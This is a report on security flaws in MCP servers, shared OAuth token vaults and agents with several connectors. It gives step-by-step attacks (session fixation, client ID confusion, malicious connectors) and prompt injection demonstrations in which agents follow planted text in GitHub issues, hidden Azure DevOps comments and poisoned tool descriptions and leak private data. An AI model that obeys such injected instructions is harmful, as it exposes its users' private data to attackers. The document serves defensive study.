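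Pillar Security demonstrated this in a test environment and reported it on 2 August 2026. Eight days later, Grafana released a version that lets operators require a token from every caller. Grafana considered this a security improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, because the server had never included a check on incoming requests. Operators who leave the option off are still exposed if others can reach the server, although the new version logs an error when someone opens an unprotected server to other machines.

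### The protocol or its developers

Grafana's answer leads to a dispute about who is responsible. Huang and colleagues hold that caller identity confusion "does not reflect a flaw in the MCP specification itself". MCP allows a server to store and reuse an authorization, and leaves developers to decide whom it covers. On this view, the developers failed to bind authorizations to callers.

The checker classed 2,554 servers as secure, which supports this view because their developers worked under the same rules. According to Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist*, the rules also forbid servers from using sessions for authentication and recommend tying each session identifier to information about the user. A developer in Grafana's position might be tempted to use sessions for authentication.

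The US National Security Agency is more critical of the protocol in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which faults MCP's "flexible and underspecified design" and notes that developers can choose whether to link a session to an identity. Authorization has also been optional in the Model Context Protocol (2025) since at least March 2025. Huang and colleagues come close to the agency's position when they blame the outcome of their code-management example partly on MCP not requiring a server to authenticate its callers.

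A developer who omits a check is responsible for that server. But about half of several thousand servers have the same kind of gap, and asking each developer to be more careful is unlikely to close it. The agency's case for clearer rules and safer defaults is stronger. Zhou and colleagues found a server containing customer records whose owner had forgotten to add authentication. A default that refused unknown callers would have protected those records.

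Stricter rules would still leave room for many errors. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth, for which the protocol gives detailed instructions, and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Only these 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth could be tested from outside, so the result may not hold for servers behind strict company controls.

Huang and colleagues propose two defences. The first is to confine the server so that it can open only certain files or contact only certain services. This limits what an unknown caller can do, but a Slack server must still be able to contact Slack, even when the caller is unknown. The second is to create a separate session for each connection when a client first identifies itself, bind the user's token and the client's identity to the session, and check every later call against it.

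The second defence addresses the cause. In the proposal's sample code, the server compares a client name received with the connection to a name stored beside the token, but if the caller can choose the name it sends, a match is no better proof of identity than the email address was at ServiceNow. The design also depends on an opening exchange and a session, both of which the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed in July. A server that follows the current version has to verify the caller from a credential sent with each request.

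## Shared token vaults: permission given to one agent used by another

Huang and colleagues want MCP servers to store each token together with the identity of the person who approved it. Token vaults, shared services that obtain and store access tokens for many agents, already record an owner for every token. But an attacker who interferes while a user is giving permission can make the vault record the attacker as the owner. Later checks then offer no protection, because they compare each request with that record.

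Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Samsung Research America, which presented its results at three security conferences in 2025 and 2026. The attacks exploit an unverified caller, since the vault does not establish who is completing a login or which agent will benefit. None of them requires prompt injection, and a more careful language model would not prevent them.

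### Why agents share a vault

Before agents became common, a handful of large integration platforms, such as Microsoft Power Automate, both connected users' accounts and stored the tokens. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 Black Hat talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues, describes how this changed when many outside developers began building agents, each of which needs a separate token for each user at each service. OAuth is easy to get wrong, so companies that sell tools for building agents offer to handle it for developers and keep the tokens in a shared vault.

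The agent then stores only a connection identifier, which is not secret. When it needs the user's files, it sends the vault this identifier and its developer's key. Some vaults return the token, while others make the request themselves and return the result.

A shared vault sensibly puts one experienced team in charge of the tokens instead of hundreds of inexperienced ones. But OAuth assumes that a single application tracks who is logged in and obtains the token. With a vault, the agent's application still tracks the login, but the vault obtains the token. The standard does not specify how the two should coordinate, so vendors designed their own methods.

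A connection is the vault's record of one permission, and it binds a token to a user, an agent and a connector. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, list the tenant in place of the agent. A tenant is a customer with its own area in a shared service, here usually a developer who builds agents. Suppose Dana wants her calendar agent to save meeting notes in Dropbox, a file-storage service:

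1. The agent's application sends the vault Dana's user identifier, the name of the Dropbox connector and the developer's key.
2. The vault creates an empty connection and returns its identifier, with a web address where Dana can give permission.
3. Dana opens the address in her browser and approves the request at Dropbox.
4. Dropbox sends her browser back to the vault with a short-lived code. The vault exchanges the code for a token and puts the token into the connection.

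The last step goes wrong because Dana has accounts with the calendar agent and Dropbox but not with the vault. The vault therefore receives a code from a browser it can't link to any user, and has to use other evidence to determine which connection the token belongs in.

### The user: a victim completes the attacker's login

In the attack that Luo and colleagues call cross-user OAuth session fixation, the attacker is an ordinary user of an honest agent. It works as follows:

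1. The attacker logs in to the agent's application and asks to connect Dropbox. The vault creates a connection in the attacker's name.
2. The attacker sends the resulting web address to the victim instead of opening it.
3. The victim opens the address and reaches Dropbox's genuine page. If the victim has approved the same application before, Dropbox may skip the question and continue automatically.
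4. The vault receives the code and puts the victim's token into the attacker's connection.
5. The attacker asks the agent for files from Dropbox and receives the victim's.

Even a careful victim is unlikely to notice the attack, because the consent page belongs to Dropbox and the application may be one the victim uses every day. When Dropbox skips the consent prompt, the victim has no opportunity to refuse.

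The attack is named after an older attack on websites, in which the attacker gets a victim to log in under a session identifier that the attacker already knows. Websites now issue a new identifier at each login, which makes the old one useless. Luo and colleagues explain that this remedy does not work for vaults, because the session belongs to the attacker, who was logged in from the start, and a new identifier would still lead to the attacker's account.

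### Why PKCE and the state parameter do not help

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), one of two OAuth protections that developers might expect to stop session fixation, does not stop it. PKCE uses a secret to let the authorization server confirm that the same program requested the authorization code and exchanged it. In session fixation, the vault prepares the request and exchanges the code, so the check passes. PKCE does not check who started the flow at the agent.

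The other is the state parameter, an unpredictable value that the application sends with its request and expects back with the code. It protects against the reverse attack, in which the attacker inserts a code for their own account into the victim's flow. The victim then unknowingly works in the attacker's account and might save private files there. An application that ties the state value to the victim's browser can reject the inserted code.

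In session fixation, the state value comes back unchanged and leads to a genuine connection, but that connection belongs to the attacker. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* that this breaks the existing rule, read strictly, because the value should be tied to the browser that started the flow. But the vault often has no session with that browser, because the user may have logged in on the agent's own website or in a phone app that opens a separate browser for the approval.

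Some applications work around this with a preliminary web address that contains a session identifier. Whoever opens the address gets a cookie, a small record that a website stores in a browser. When the code arrives, the application checks for that cookie in the same browser. If the victim opened the address through the attacker's link, the victim's browser has the cookie and the check succeeds. A developer can therefore implement the usual state check correctly and still be vulnerable.

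### The agent: one identity for many agents

Each application that uses OAuth normally registers with the service and receives a client identifier. A vault's operator often registers once with each popular service and lets all agents on the vault share that identifier. This saves developers the work of registering with services such as Dropbox or Outlook themselves. It also means that every agent on the vault appears to Dropbox as the same application.

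Suppose Dana has allowed her calendar agent to access her Dropbox account. Dropbox records her consent under the vault's identifier. An attacker then builds another agent on the same vault and gets Dana to open a link that starts a connection for it. Dropbox matches the vault's identifier to her earlier consent and issues a code without asking her again. The vault stores the resulting token in a connection that belongs to the attacker's agent. Luo and colleagues call this client ID confusion.

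The vault is a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. It can obtain access that Dana granted for one purpose, and its request to Dropbox does not show on whose behalf it is acting. Dropbox cannot correct the mistake because the vault is the only caller it can see, and it has identified the vault correctly.

Würtele and colleagues describe the same fault in any broker, meaning an intermediary that obtains access for several applications, whether or not it is part of a commercial platform. They add that applications under common control may reasonably share one registration and one consent. A company that runs both its calendar agent and its expense agent could therefore let them share an identity, but sharing one is dangerous when unrelated parties run the agents.

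### The connector: a code sent to the wrong server

The remaining attack exploits a reversal of who trusts whom. In ordinary OAuth, unknown applications register with a well-known authorization server such as Google's. On an integration platform, as Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, point out, the well-known company runs the application, and outsiders add connectors with authorization servers of their own. One of those outsiders may be dishonest:

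1. The attacker adds a connector and names their own machine as its authorization server.
2. The victim starts to connect it, perhaps by opening a link. The vault notes which connector is in use and sends the victim's browser to the attacker's server.
3. The attacker's server redirects the browser to Dropbox. The victim has approved the vault's application before, so Dropbox issues a code.
4. Dropbox returns the browser to the vault's return address, which all connectors share. According to the vault's notes, the code came from the attacker's connector, so the vault sends it to the attacker's server for exchange.
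5. The attacker uses the stolen code to complete a Dropbox connection of their own. The vault exchanges it and links the victim's Dropbox account to the attacker.

The attacker needs the last step to make the vault exchange the code, because a code is normally useless without the vault's own credentials. The state parameter again gives no protection, because the attacker's server passes on the value it received.

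The team first studied this attack on platforms that serve a single company's product, in a paper for USENIX Security 2025. Of 18 popular platforms for automating work, controlling homes or running virtual assistants, 11 were vulnerable. Five others were vulnerable to the reverse attack, which links the attacker's account to the victim's platform account, so the platform may send the victim's private data to the attacker. On nine of these 16 platforms, the attack needed only one click from the victim. The affected products included Microsoft Power Automate, Amazon Alexa and Google Home, and one of the flaws received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

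On those platforms, the attacker usually had to get a malicious connector into a public marketplace. This was only modestly difficult, because the attacker could keep the connector's server harmless until the platform approved it. Shared vaults remove this step, because any developer can become a tenant and add custom connectors. Even a company that allows no outside connectors can be at risk from another tenant of the same vault.

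At Black Hat, the team demonstrated this on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. The victim's agent admitted only accounts from the victim's organization, so the attacker could not log in. The attacker built a separate agent on the same platform and configured it with a malicious login server. When the victim clicked once, the login code meant for the victim's agent went to the attacker, who used it to log in to that agent as the victim. The attacker could then use all the data and connectors the victim could use there. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and has fixed it.

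### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, uses the kind of vault described above. According to AWS, authorized agents can retrieve a token stored in the vault and use it at the outside service. Luo and colleagues demonstrated that an attacker could take over a victim's Dropbox access through either the user or the connector. Amazon has fixed both vulnerabilities.

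To counter session fixation, Amazon adopted what the researchers call the post-redirect pattern. After the user approves the request, the vault redirects the browser to the agent's own application, where the user has a login session. The application reads the user's identity from that session and reports it to the vault through an API call, which AWS documents in *CompleteResourceTokenAuth*. The vault obtains the token only if that user started the flow. When a victim opens an attacker's link, the application finds either the victim's session or no session, so the vault obtains no token.

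This fix gives developers back some of the work that the vault was supposed to do for them. According to AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, an application in production must host the extra address, register it and check the current user's session. Amazon's starter toolkit does all of this automatically during local development, so a developer may not encounter the requirement until deployment. The vault also has to rely on the application to identify the current user correctly. If the application reported the user who started the flow without checking who was in the browser now, the attack would be possible again.

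The extra redirect can also introduce a flaw that lets an attacker choose where the vault sends the browser next, and the victim's code may then go straight to the attacker. The Black Hat team found two such flaws at Microsoft, one in Azure Logic Apps and one in Power Automate and Power Apps. Microsoft rated one critical, and the team showed that it could be used to steal Outlook emails. Both are now fixed. AgentCore guards against this by accepting only addresses that the developer has registered for the agent, according to AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token*.

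Amazon also replaced the single return address that its vault had used for all tenants and connectors. Each connector now has a unique address ending in a long identifier, and the vault checks that a code arrives at the address of the connector in use. In the Dropbox example, the attacker's connector would be in use but the code would arrive at Dropbox's address, so the vault would stop the flow.

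Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain an OAuth Access Token* describes a session check for its own vault that follows the same sequence as Amazon's and ends with a call of the same name.

### How common the flaws are

Luo and colleagues (2026) count 40 vendors whose products were susceptible to session fixation. Eight of the companies that offer shared vaults for agents also exposed their customers to attacks from other tenants. The 40 are a mix of ordinary apps with connectors, integration platforms and services for building agents, so the number is not a count of AI products. It also excludes vendors that the team examined and found safe, so it does not show the share of vendors that were vulnerable.

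For session fixation, the team built a program called OASIS that analyses Android apps without running them. It works by elimination in two stages:

1. OASIS looks for apps that probably let users link outside accounts, for example because they display the names and logos of several services together. It discards apps that obtain tokens on the phone itself or that only open other apps installed there.
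2. It then looks for code in the app that receives both the authorization code and the state value. An app with such code can check who is logged in when the approval comes back. If OASIS finds none, it treats the app as vulnerable, because the company's server is probably completing the login without that check.

The team confirmed that 27 apps link accounts and tested OASIS on them. OASIS found 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps and raised no false alarms. The sample is small, but it suggests that most apps of this kind lacked the check. OASIS does not detect attacks between tenants, so the count of eight must come from a separate examination of the vaults.

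The Black Hat talk gives a better idea of how common the flaws are among vaults. It lists seven services, including two from Microsoft, with 16 flaws in total:

| Flaw | Number found | Services affected |
|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Redirect to an address the attacker chose | 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Client ID confusion | 3 | At least 3 of 7 |
| Code sent to the attacker's connector | 6 | At least 6 of 7 |

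The last two rows give minimums because the team left one result unresolved in each. The selection probably favoured well-known products, and several vendors had already made fixes by the time of the talk. Even so, every service on the list had at least one flaw.

Only Microsoft's two services were safe from session fixation. Unlike the other vendors, Microsoft had already dealt with a phishing attack on one of its services, and it published a security advisory about the attack in 2018. This suggests that the flaw could have been found well before agents made vaults popular.

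### The same fault in MCP proxies

An MCP server can have the shared-identity problem without belonging to a vault. For example, an MCP proxy is a server that connects many MCP clients to another company's service and appears there as a single application. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers they tested obtained access to another service this way.

The Model Context Protocol project warns of an attack on proxies that support dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself and receive a client identifier. Suppose Dana has approved a proxy's access to her files. The file service stores a consent cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own server as the return address, and sends Dana a link. When she opens it, the proxy forwards her to the file service under its usual identity.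 The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends its own authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to Dana's files.

This attack works only if four conditions hold: the proxy uses one fixed identity at the outside service, it lets clients register themselves, the service remembers consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. Only the last is clearly a mistake. The others are ordinary conveniences, and the proxy's developer has little control over how the service remembers consent.

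This fault has appeared in FastMCP, a widely available framework for building MCP applications. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27124 FastMCP* lists missing consent verification in versions before 3.2.0, a flaw found during testing of the framework's GitHub login. A flaw in a framework is more serious than one in a single server because it affects every developer who uses the faulty component. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also includes proxies that bypass consent for each client.

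To prevent this, the proxy should show its own consent page before it sends the user to the outside service. Under the MCP guidance, the page must name the client, list the permissions it wants and show where the proxy will send the result. The proxy must remember consent for each client separately. It must also store the state value in a cookie only after the user approves the page. Otherwise, an attacker could construct a link that skips the page. Cloudflare, which offers software for running MCP servers, also tells developers to add their own consent page.

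A consent page helps only if its contents are accurate. Zhou and colleagues found servers that accepted client identifiers nobody had registered, which lets an attacker use the name of a familiar application. Others did not display the return address. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the 119 servers, which shows that few of them seriously try to check who is registering. The team tested only servers that allow dynamic registration. For ethical reasons, it did not carry any attack through to real user data, so the figure does not mean that attackers could take over accounts on nearly all of these servers.

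The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated dynamic registration, but the attack still applies to proxies that support it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the current alternative is that a client publishes a document describing itself. An attacker can also publish such a document, and the proxy would still present a single identity to the outside service. Separate consent for each client will therefore probably remain necessary.

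### Countermeasures and their costs

Würtele and colleagues are preparing an update to the security recommendations for OAuth, and two of the four authors, Kaixuan Luo and Adonis Fung, also worked on the attacks. The draft has a countermeasure for each of the three bindings:

| Binding | What the draft requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User | Confirm that the user who completes the flow is the one who started it, before exchanging the code | The agent's application often has to take part |
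| Agent | Register each agent separately at the outside service, or ask for consent at the vault for each agent | Many registrations, or an extra consent screen |
| Connector | Give each connector its own return address and compare it with the connector that started the flow | The operator has to register a new address for each connector |

The connector's binding is the easiest to repair because neither users nor the agents' developers have to do anything. But a vault that issues separate return addresses must also compare them. In the draft's example, the honest and malicious connectors have different return addresses, and the attack succeeds because the application ignores the difference.

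Registering each agent separately is the cleanest solution to client ID confusion, but it can take a lot of work. A vault with 50 connectors needs 50 registrations if all agents share them, and 10,000 if 200 agents each use every connector and register separately. Real agents use fewer connectors than that, but each developer still has to complete a registration for every service the agent uses. Shared identities were attractive because they avoided this work.

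Alternatively, the vault can show its own consent screen, which names the agent before the user reaches the outside service. Developers then avoid the separate registrations, but users may have to approve two consecutive screens, one naming the agent and the other naming the vault. Many users will not know what the vault is, and some will approve both screens without reading them. A consent screen is still clearly better than giving a stranger's agent access without asking the user. A vault could also combine the two methods, using separate registrations for agents that handle sensitive data and consent screens for the rest.

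Session fixation is hardest to prevent in chat apps. Developers publish agents in Slack, Telegram, Discord and Facebook Messenger, where the user's only session with the agent is inside the app. After the user approves access in a browser, the browser can easily reopen the app, but Luo and colleagues found that it cannot easily return to the particular agent with proof of who is using the browser. A fix like Amazon's therefore doesn't work there.

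Copilot Studio and Azure AI Bot Service instead ask the user to copy a PIN into the chat, and the vault checks it. An attacker who started the flow controls the chat but cannot see the PIN, so the attack fails unless the victim shares it. Criminals routinely persuade people to read out such codes. The PIN is still worthwhile because the attacker needs a conversation with the victim rather than a single click, but it is weaker than an automatic check.

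There are two other options for chat apps. The vault can show an extra consent screen after the approval, which the researchers consider a weaker defence. Alternatively, the agent can use a version of OAuth designed for approving access on a separate device, such as a phone. Few services support this version, and Würtele and colleagues note that similar attacks exist against it. In the long term, Luo and colleagues want chat apps to provide a secure way back to the agent, which only the companies that run the apps can build.

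### The state of the IETF draft

The draft belongs to the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. IETF's *Call for adoption* (2025) gave the group's members until 17 October 2025 to comment on whether to adopt it. The first working group version followed on 1 December, and Würtele and colleagues published the latest on 5 July 2026. The working group has not yet sent the draft to the committee that reviews documents before publication. This version expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

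The draft's requirements are therefore not yet binding and may still change. Vendors have little reason to wait, because the fixes for shared consent require no changes at services such as Dropbox, and the other two checks are also made by the vault and the agent. Amazon, Microsoft and the agent-tool company Arcade.dev have already adopted countermeasures. Arcade also revised its proposal for how MCP servers should send users to a web page for approval, after the researchers warned that session fixation could occur there too.

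## Several connectors in one agent: text from one service steering another

The attacks on token vaults work because the vault does not check who is completing a login. Even if every vault and MCP server did check this, and Dana's agent held only tokens she had knowingly approved, an outsider could still reach her private data by writing something the agent reads. The services need no link to each other, because the agent's language model connects them.

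### How a model joins separate services

Suppose Dana connects her agent to a public bug tracker and to her company's file store. The two services don't communicate with each other or share credentials. When the agent reads a bug report, the host adds the report to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context already holds Dana's request, the descriptions of all the tools and the results of earlier calls. A sentence in the bug report can therefore lead the agent to request a file from the file store and post its contents in a public comment on the report.

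This is prompt injection with a verified caller, as in the ServiceNow ticket test, but here a single agent has all the access the attacker needs, so it does not have to recruit another agent.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Dana's bug tracker exposes the agent to text from strangers and lets it publish comments, but holds nothing private. Her file store holds private data that strangers cannot write to. Each connector could pass a security review by itself, but an agent with both meets all three conditions.

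When an agent has *n* connectors, text from each one can influence calls to the other *n* − 1, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible routes from one connector to another. Two connectors have 2 routes, five have 20 and ten have 90. Most of these routes are harmless, but a company that reviews ten connectors separately has not checked any of the 90 routes between them.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 of them (27.2%) offered at least one tool that could be used in such an attack to take in outside content, read private data or send data over a network. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so most complete attack routes in that collection would run through more than one server. A single server is enough, however, if it gives access to both public and private material.

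### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub's official MCP server gives that kind of access. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private, and by default anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that starts from such an issue. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects. It connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time. The attack went as follows:

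1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository and put instructions to an agent in it.
2. The owner asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the issue and, following the instructions, read the owner's private repositories.
4. The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project, in the public repository and included the private information.
5. The attacker, like anyone else, could read the pull request.

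The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant notes that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching, and the attack relies on this habit. A user who read every confirmation could have stopped the attack before the agent accessed a private repository, or later, before it opened the pull request.

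Invariant Labs argues that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem with a patch. The first claim is right, since the server carried out requests that a properly authenticated owner was entitled to make. The second is a little too strong, because a server could withhold issues written by people with no rights in the repository, though the agent would then be of little use for sorting the public's bug reports. More simply, the owner could have used a token that covered only the public repository, which would have stopped the attack at step 3 whatever the model did. Invariant considers such tokens too rigid for agents and recommends its own product, Guardrails, which applies rules while the agent runs.

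The developer akhilesharora found no reply from GitHub about the attack (*Exfil through an approved tool*, part of a security tool's documentation). A member of the public filed a reproduction of it in August 2025, which went stale without an official answer. In the same month, GitHub (2025) introduced scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories, and presented this as protection against prompt injection. The scanning closes a common route for stolen credentials, but it would have let Invariant's pull request through, because the private data there was a salary and a plan to move abroad. Neither source reports a fix for the attack itself.

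### A comment that the reviewer cannot see

The owner in Invariant's demonstration could have read the issue before sending an agent to it. That precaution would not have helped against an attack that researchers at Manifold Security disclosed in July 2026. The attack involved Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store code, internal wikis and the pipelines that build their software.

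*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack that requires access to only one project. The attacker creates a plausible pull request and puts instructions in an HTML comment in its description. The Azure DevOps web page doesn't display the comment, but the API returns it, so the developer's agent reads instructions that the developer can't see. In the demonstration, when the developer asked for a review, the agent opened a pipeline in another project, fetched confidential wiki pages from that project and posted them on the attacker's pull request. The attacker had no access to the other project, but the agent acted with the permissions of the developer, who did.

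Microsoft had already built a protection called spotlighting into the server, which marks text from outside sources so that a model can more easily tell that text from instructions. The tools that returned pipeline and wiki content used it, but the tool that returned pull request descriptions did not, even though descriptions were the text that an attacker with little access could most easily write. Marking descriptions too is an obvious but partial fix. The server could also remove comments that the web page hides, so that attackers would have to put their instructions in visible text, where a reviewer might notice them.

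Microsoft acknowledged the report and triaged it. Underhill, writing on 22 July 2026, mentions no completed fix. The article does not name the model or give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was still possible 14 months after Invariant's, but not how often it works. Underhill points out that some companies start agent reviews automatically for each new pull request. In that case the attacker does not have to wait for someone to request a review.

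### A malicious tool that never runs

In the GitHub and Azure DevOps attacks, all the tools were legitimate, and the hostile text was in the material they fetched. An attacker who can get the user to install a tool can also put hostile text in the tool's description, which the host adds to the model's context. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) shows how one tool's description can change the way an agent uses another tool.

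The agent in this test had two MCP servers. One was a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description of the tool and approved it. When the attacker's server started for the second time, it supplied a different description with instructions for the model to send WhatsApp messages to another number and include the user's earlier chats. The programs that Invariant examined did not notify users when a description changed.

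The agent misused the trusted WhatsApp tool after reading the fact tool's description, and never had to call the fact tool itself. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have prevented this, because the server's code did no harm. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent it either, because the agent reads and sends messages as the user.

The program asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and the message appeared to be a short greeting. A long run of spaces after the greeting pushed the chat history out of view. A user could find it only by scrolling sideways, and the window had no visible scroll bar. Confirmation is a much weaker safeguard if the window does not show everything the user is approving.

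Two days later Invariant added a test without a malicious server, in which the attacker only sent the victim a WhatsApp message. This also worked, though it exposed contacts rather than chats. The team found it harder, and the text from the first test failed until they disguised it as the end of a message record. Invariant suggests that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, perhaps because developers train them to. If so, an attacker's text has more influence in the description of an installed tool, even one the agent never uses, than in a message the agent reads through a tool.

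The two kinds of attack need partly different remedies. A host can store each tool description when it is approved and ask for approval again if it changes, which would have exposed the fact tool. This check would not have caught the WhatsApp message or the GitHub issue, because an agent that reads messages and issues has to accept new text all the time.

Getting a malicious tool installed may not be very hard. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. In 2026 Microsoft's incident response team published a guide to detecting and containing attacks that use MCP tools, which it describes as the fastest-growing part of the agent supply chain.

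### How many honest tools a malicious one can exploit

Each of Invariant's tests involved one combination of tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 legitimate tools to find out how many could be exploited by a malicious tool that a developer had added to the same agent. The 66 came from the collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents.

The malicious tools get the agent to call them by offering a service that seems to belong with the honest tool. For example, a YouTube search tool takes input in an unusual format. A malicious tool can offer to prepare that input, so the agent calls it just before every search, and it can then change the search terms. Another malicious tool claimed to check financial data but raised the share prices in it by 10%. A third offered to check whether a location was correct and asked for the user's current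 address to do so.

The team automated the attack with a program called Chord, which works in three stages:

1. Chord writes a malicious tool for the honest tool under test and runs an agent on five suitable requests. If the agent calls the malicious tool at the intended point in fewer than three of the five runs, Chord can improve the description and try again.
2. Chord tests whether the malicious tool can obtain data that the honest tool produced.
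3. Chord tests whether the malicious tool can alter the honest tool's input or results.

The first stage succeeded for 75% of the 66 tools. Of those, 72% also leaked data and 68% let the malicious tool alter information (about 54% and 51% of all the tools tested). These percentages count tools for which Chord eventually found a working attack, so they do not measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They also assume that the developer has already installed the malicious tool.

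One of the team's smaller experiments suggests that a model may need little persuasion to choose a malicious tool. The team gave an agent running on Qwen2.5 a choice between Google Search and a malicious search tool whose description claimed it was optimized for quick responses. The agent chose the malicious tool for all 30 queries. Like the exaggerated agent card in the SpiderLabs test, the claim contained no instruction that a filter could recognize.

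### Whether more connectors mean more risk

Maloyan and Namiot varied the number of tools an agent had, which *Les Dissonances* did not. They connected the agent to between one and five MCP servers, one of which the attacker controlled, and reported an attack success rate of 78.3% with five servers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024. Press reports often wrongly credit the 78.3% figure to Unit 42.

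*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) also varied the number of servers, using GPT-4.1 on financial tasks. The table combines the two experiments. "Spread" is the share of attacks that Maloyan and Namiot counted as also compromising what other servers did.

| Connected servers | Attack success (Maloyan and Namiot) | Spread (Maloyan and Namiot) | Attack success (*MCP-SafetyBench*) | Legitimate tasks completed (*MCP-SafetyBench*) |
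|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% | 43.4% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 45.3% | 28.3% |
| 4 | – | – | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% | – | – |

Attacks succeeded more often with more servers in both experiments, but from two servers to three the rate rose by almost 9 percentage points in one and by less than 2 in *MCP-SafetyBench*. The percentages in *MCP-SafetyBench* fit a set of 53 tasks. If there were 53, the attacks succeeded 23, 24 and 25 times as servers were added, and an increase of one success at each step could easily be chance.

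The steeper rise that Maloyan and Namiot measured is harder to dismiss, but the number of connectors may not be the only cause. Their honest servers gave access to files, code repositories, a database and Slack. Adding a database gives an attacker more to steal, and adding Slack gives them a way to send it out. An agent with five connectors that only look up public information would probably be safer than one with two that complete Willison's trifecta. The 78.3% figure comes from these particular servers and older models, so it is a poor estimate for a company that connects five different servers today.

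Maloyan and Namiot also blame MCP itself. Attacks from one server on another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% of the time when the agent called equivalent tools directly. They attribute the difference to the lack of boundaries between MCP servers. That doesn't fully explain it, because an agent that calls its tools directly also mixes their results in one context. Something else about the two set-ups may have contributed.

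They criticize one feature specific to the protocol. In the MCP version they analysed, from December 2024, a server could label text as coming from the user when asking the host's model to complete it. None of the three host applications they examined showed users where such a request came from. Attacks using this feature succeeded in 58% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. Here a label showing the true source would help directly, since the host knows which server sent the request.

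### Rules about which data may cross

A developer can simply instruct the agent not to pass data between servers without asking. When Maloyan and Namiot added such an instruction, the success rate of attacks across servers fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. That is better than nothing, but the attacker's text competes with the developer's for the same model's attention. Software outside the model can enforce the rule instead, and they measured what this costs:

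| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding all exchange between services stops most attacks, but the agent then fails at more than a third of its tasks, and people often connect several services in order to combine them. Asking the user for approval halves the attack success rate and lowers task completion by about 7 percentage points. Approval is the default in AttestMCP, the extension to MCP that Maloyan and Namiot propose. When they compare AttestMCP with the plain instruction, however, they give its attack success rate as 8.7%, which they measured under the strict rule that forbids all exchange. The fair comparison is 31.7% for AttestMCP with user approval against 47.2% for the plain instruction, and real users may approve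 more carelessly than the experiment assumes, as the WhatsApp window suggests.

A rule about servers would also have missed both attacks on code repositories. The agent reached Invariant's public and private repositories through the same GitHub server, and the two Azure DevOps projects through the same Microsoft server, so no data passed from one server to another until it was already public. To catch them, the rule has to distinguish between individual repositories or projects.

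Invariant Labs proposes such a rule for GitHub. Once an agent has used one repository, its software blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. This would have stopped the demonstration at step 3, even though the model did not refuse to continue. It would also stop an owner from having the agent copy a correction from a private library into a public project. The example rule covers only repository tools, so if the agent can also send email, text in an issue could still lead it to mail out the contents of the repository it is working in.

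### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

A more precise rule needs to know where each piece of data came from and who may see it. CaMeL, the defence that Ji and colleagues led to grant the wrong person access to a home, records both. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on an earlier design by Willison that divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the parts work together:

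1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as a date from an email, a separate quarantined model extracts it. That model cannot send instructions back to the privileged one.
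4. The interpreter stores each extracted value with labels for its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values it would receive and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The separation of the models protects the sequence of actions, and the labels are meant to protect the data that each step uses.

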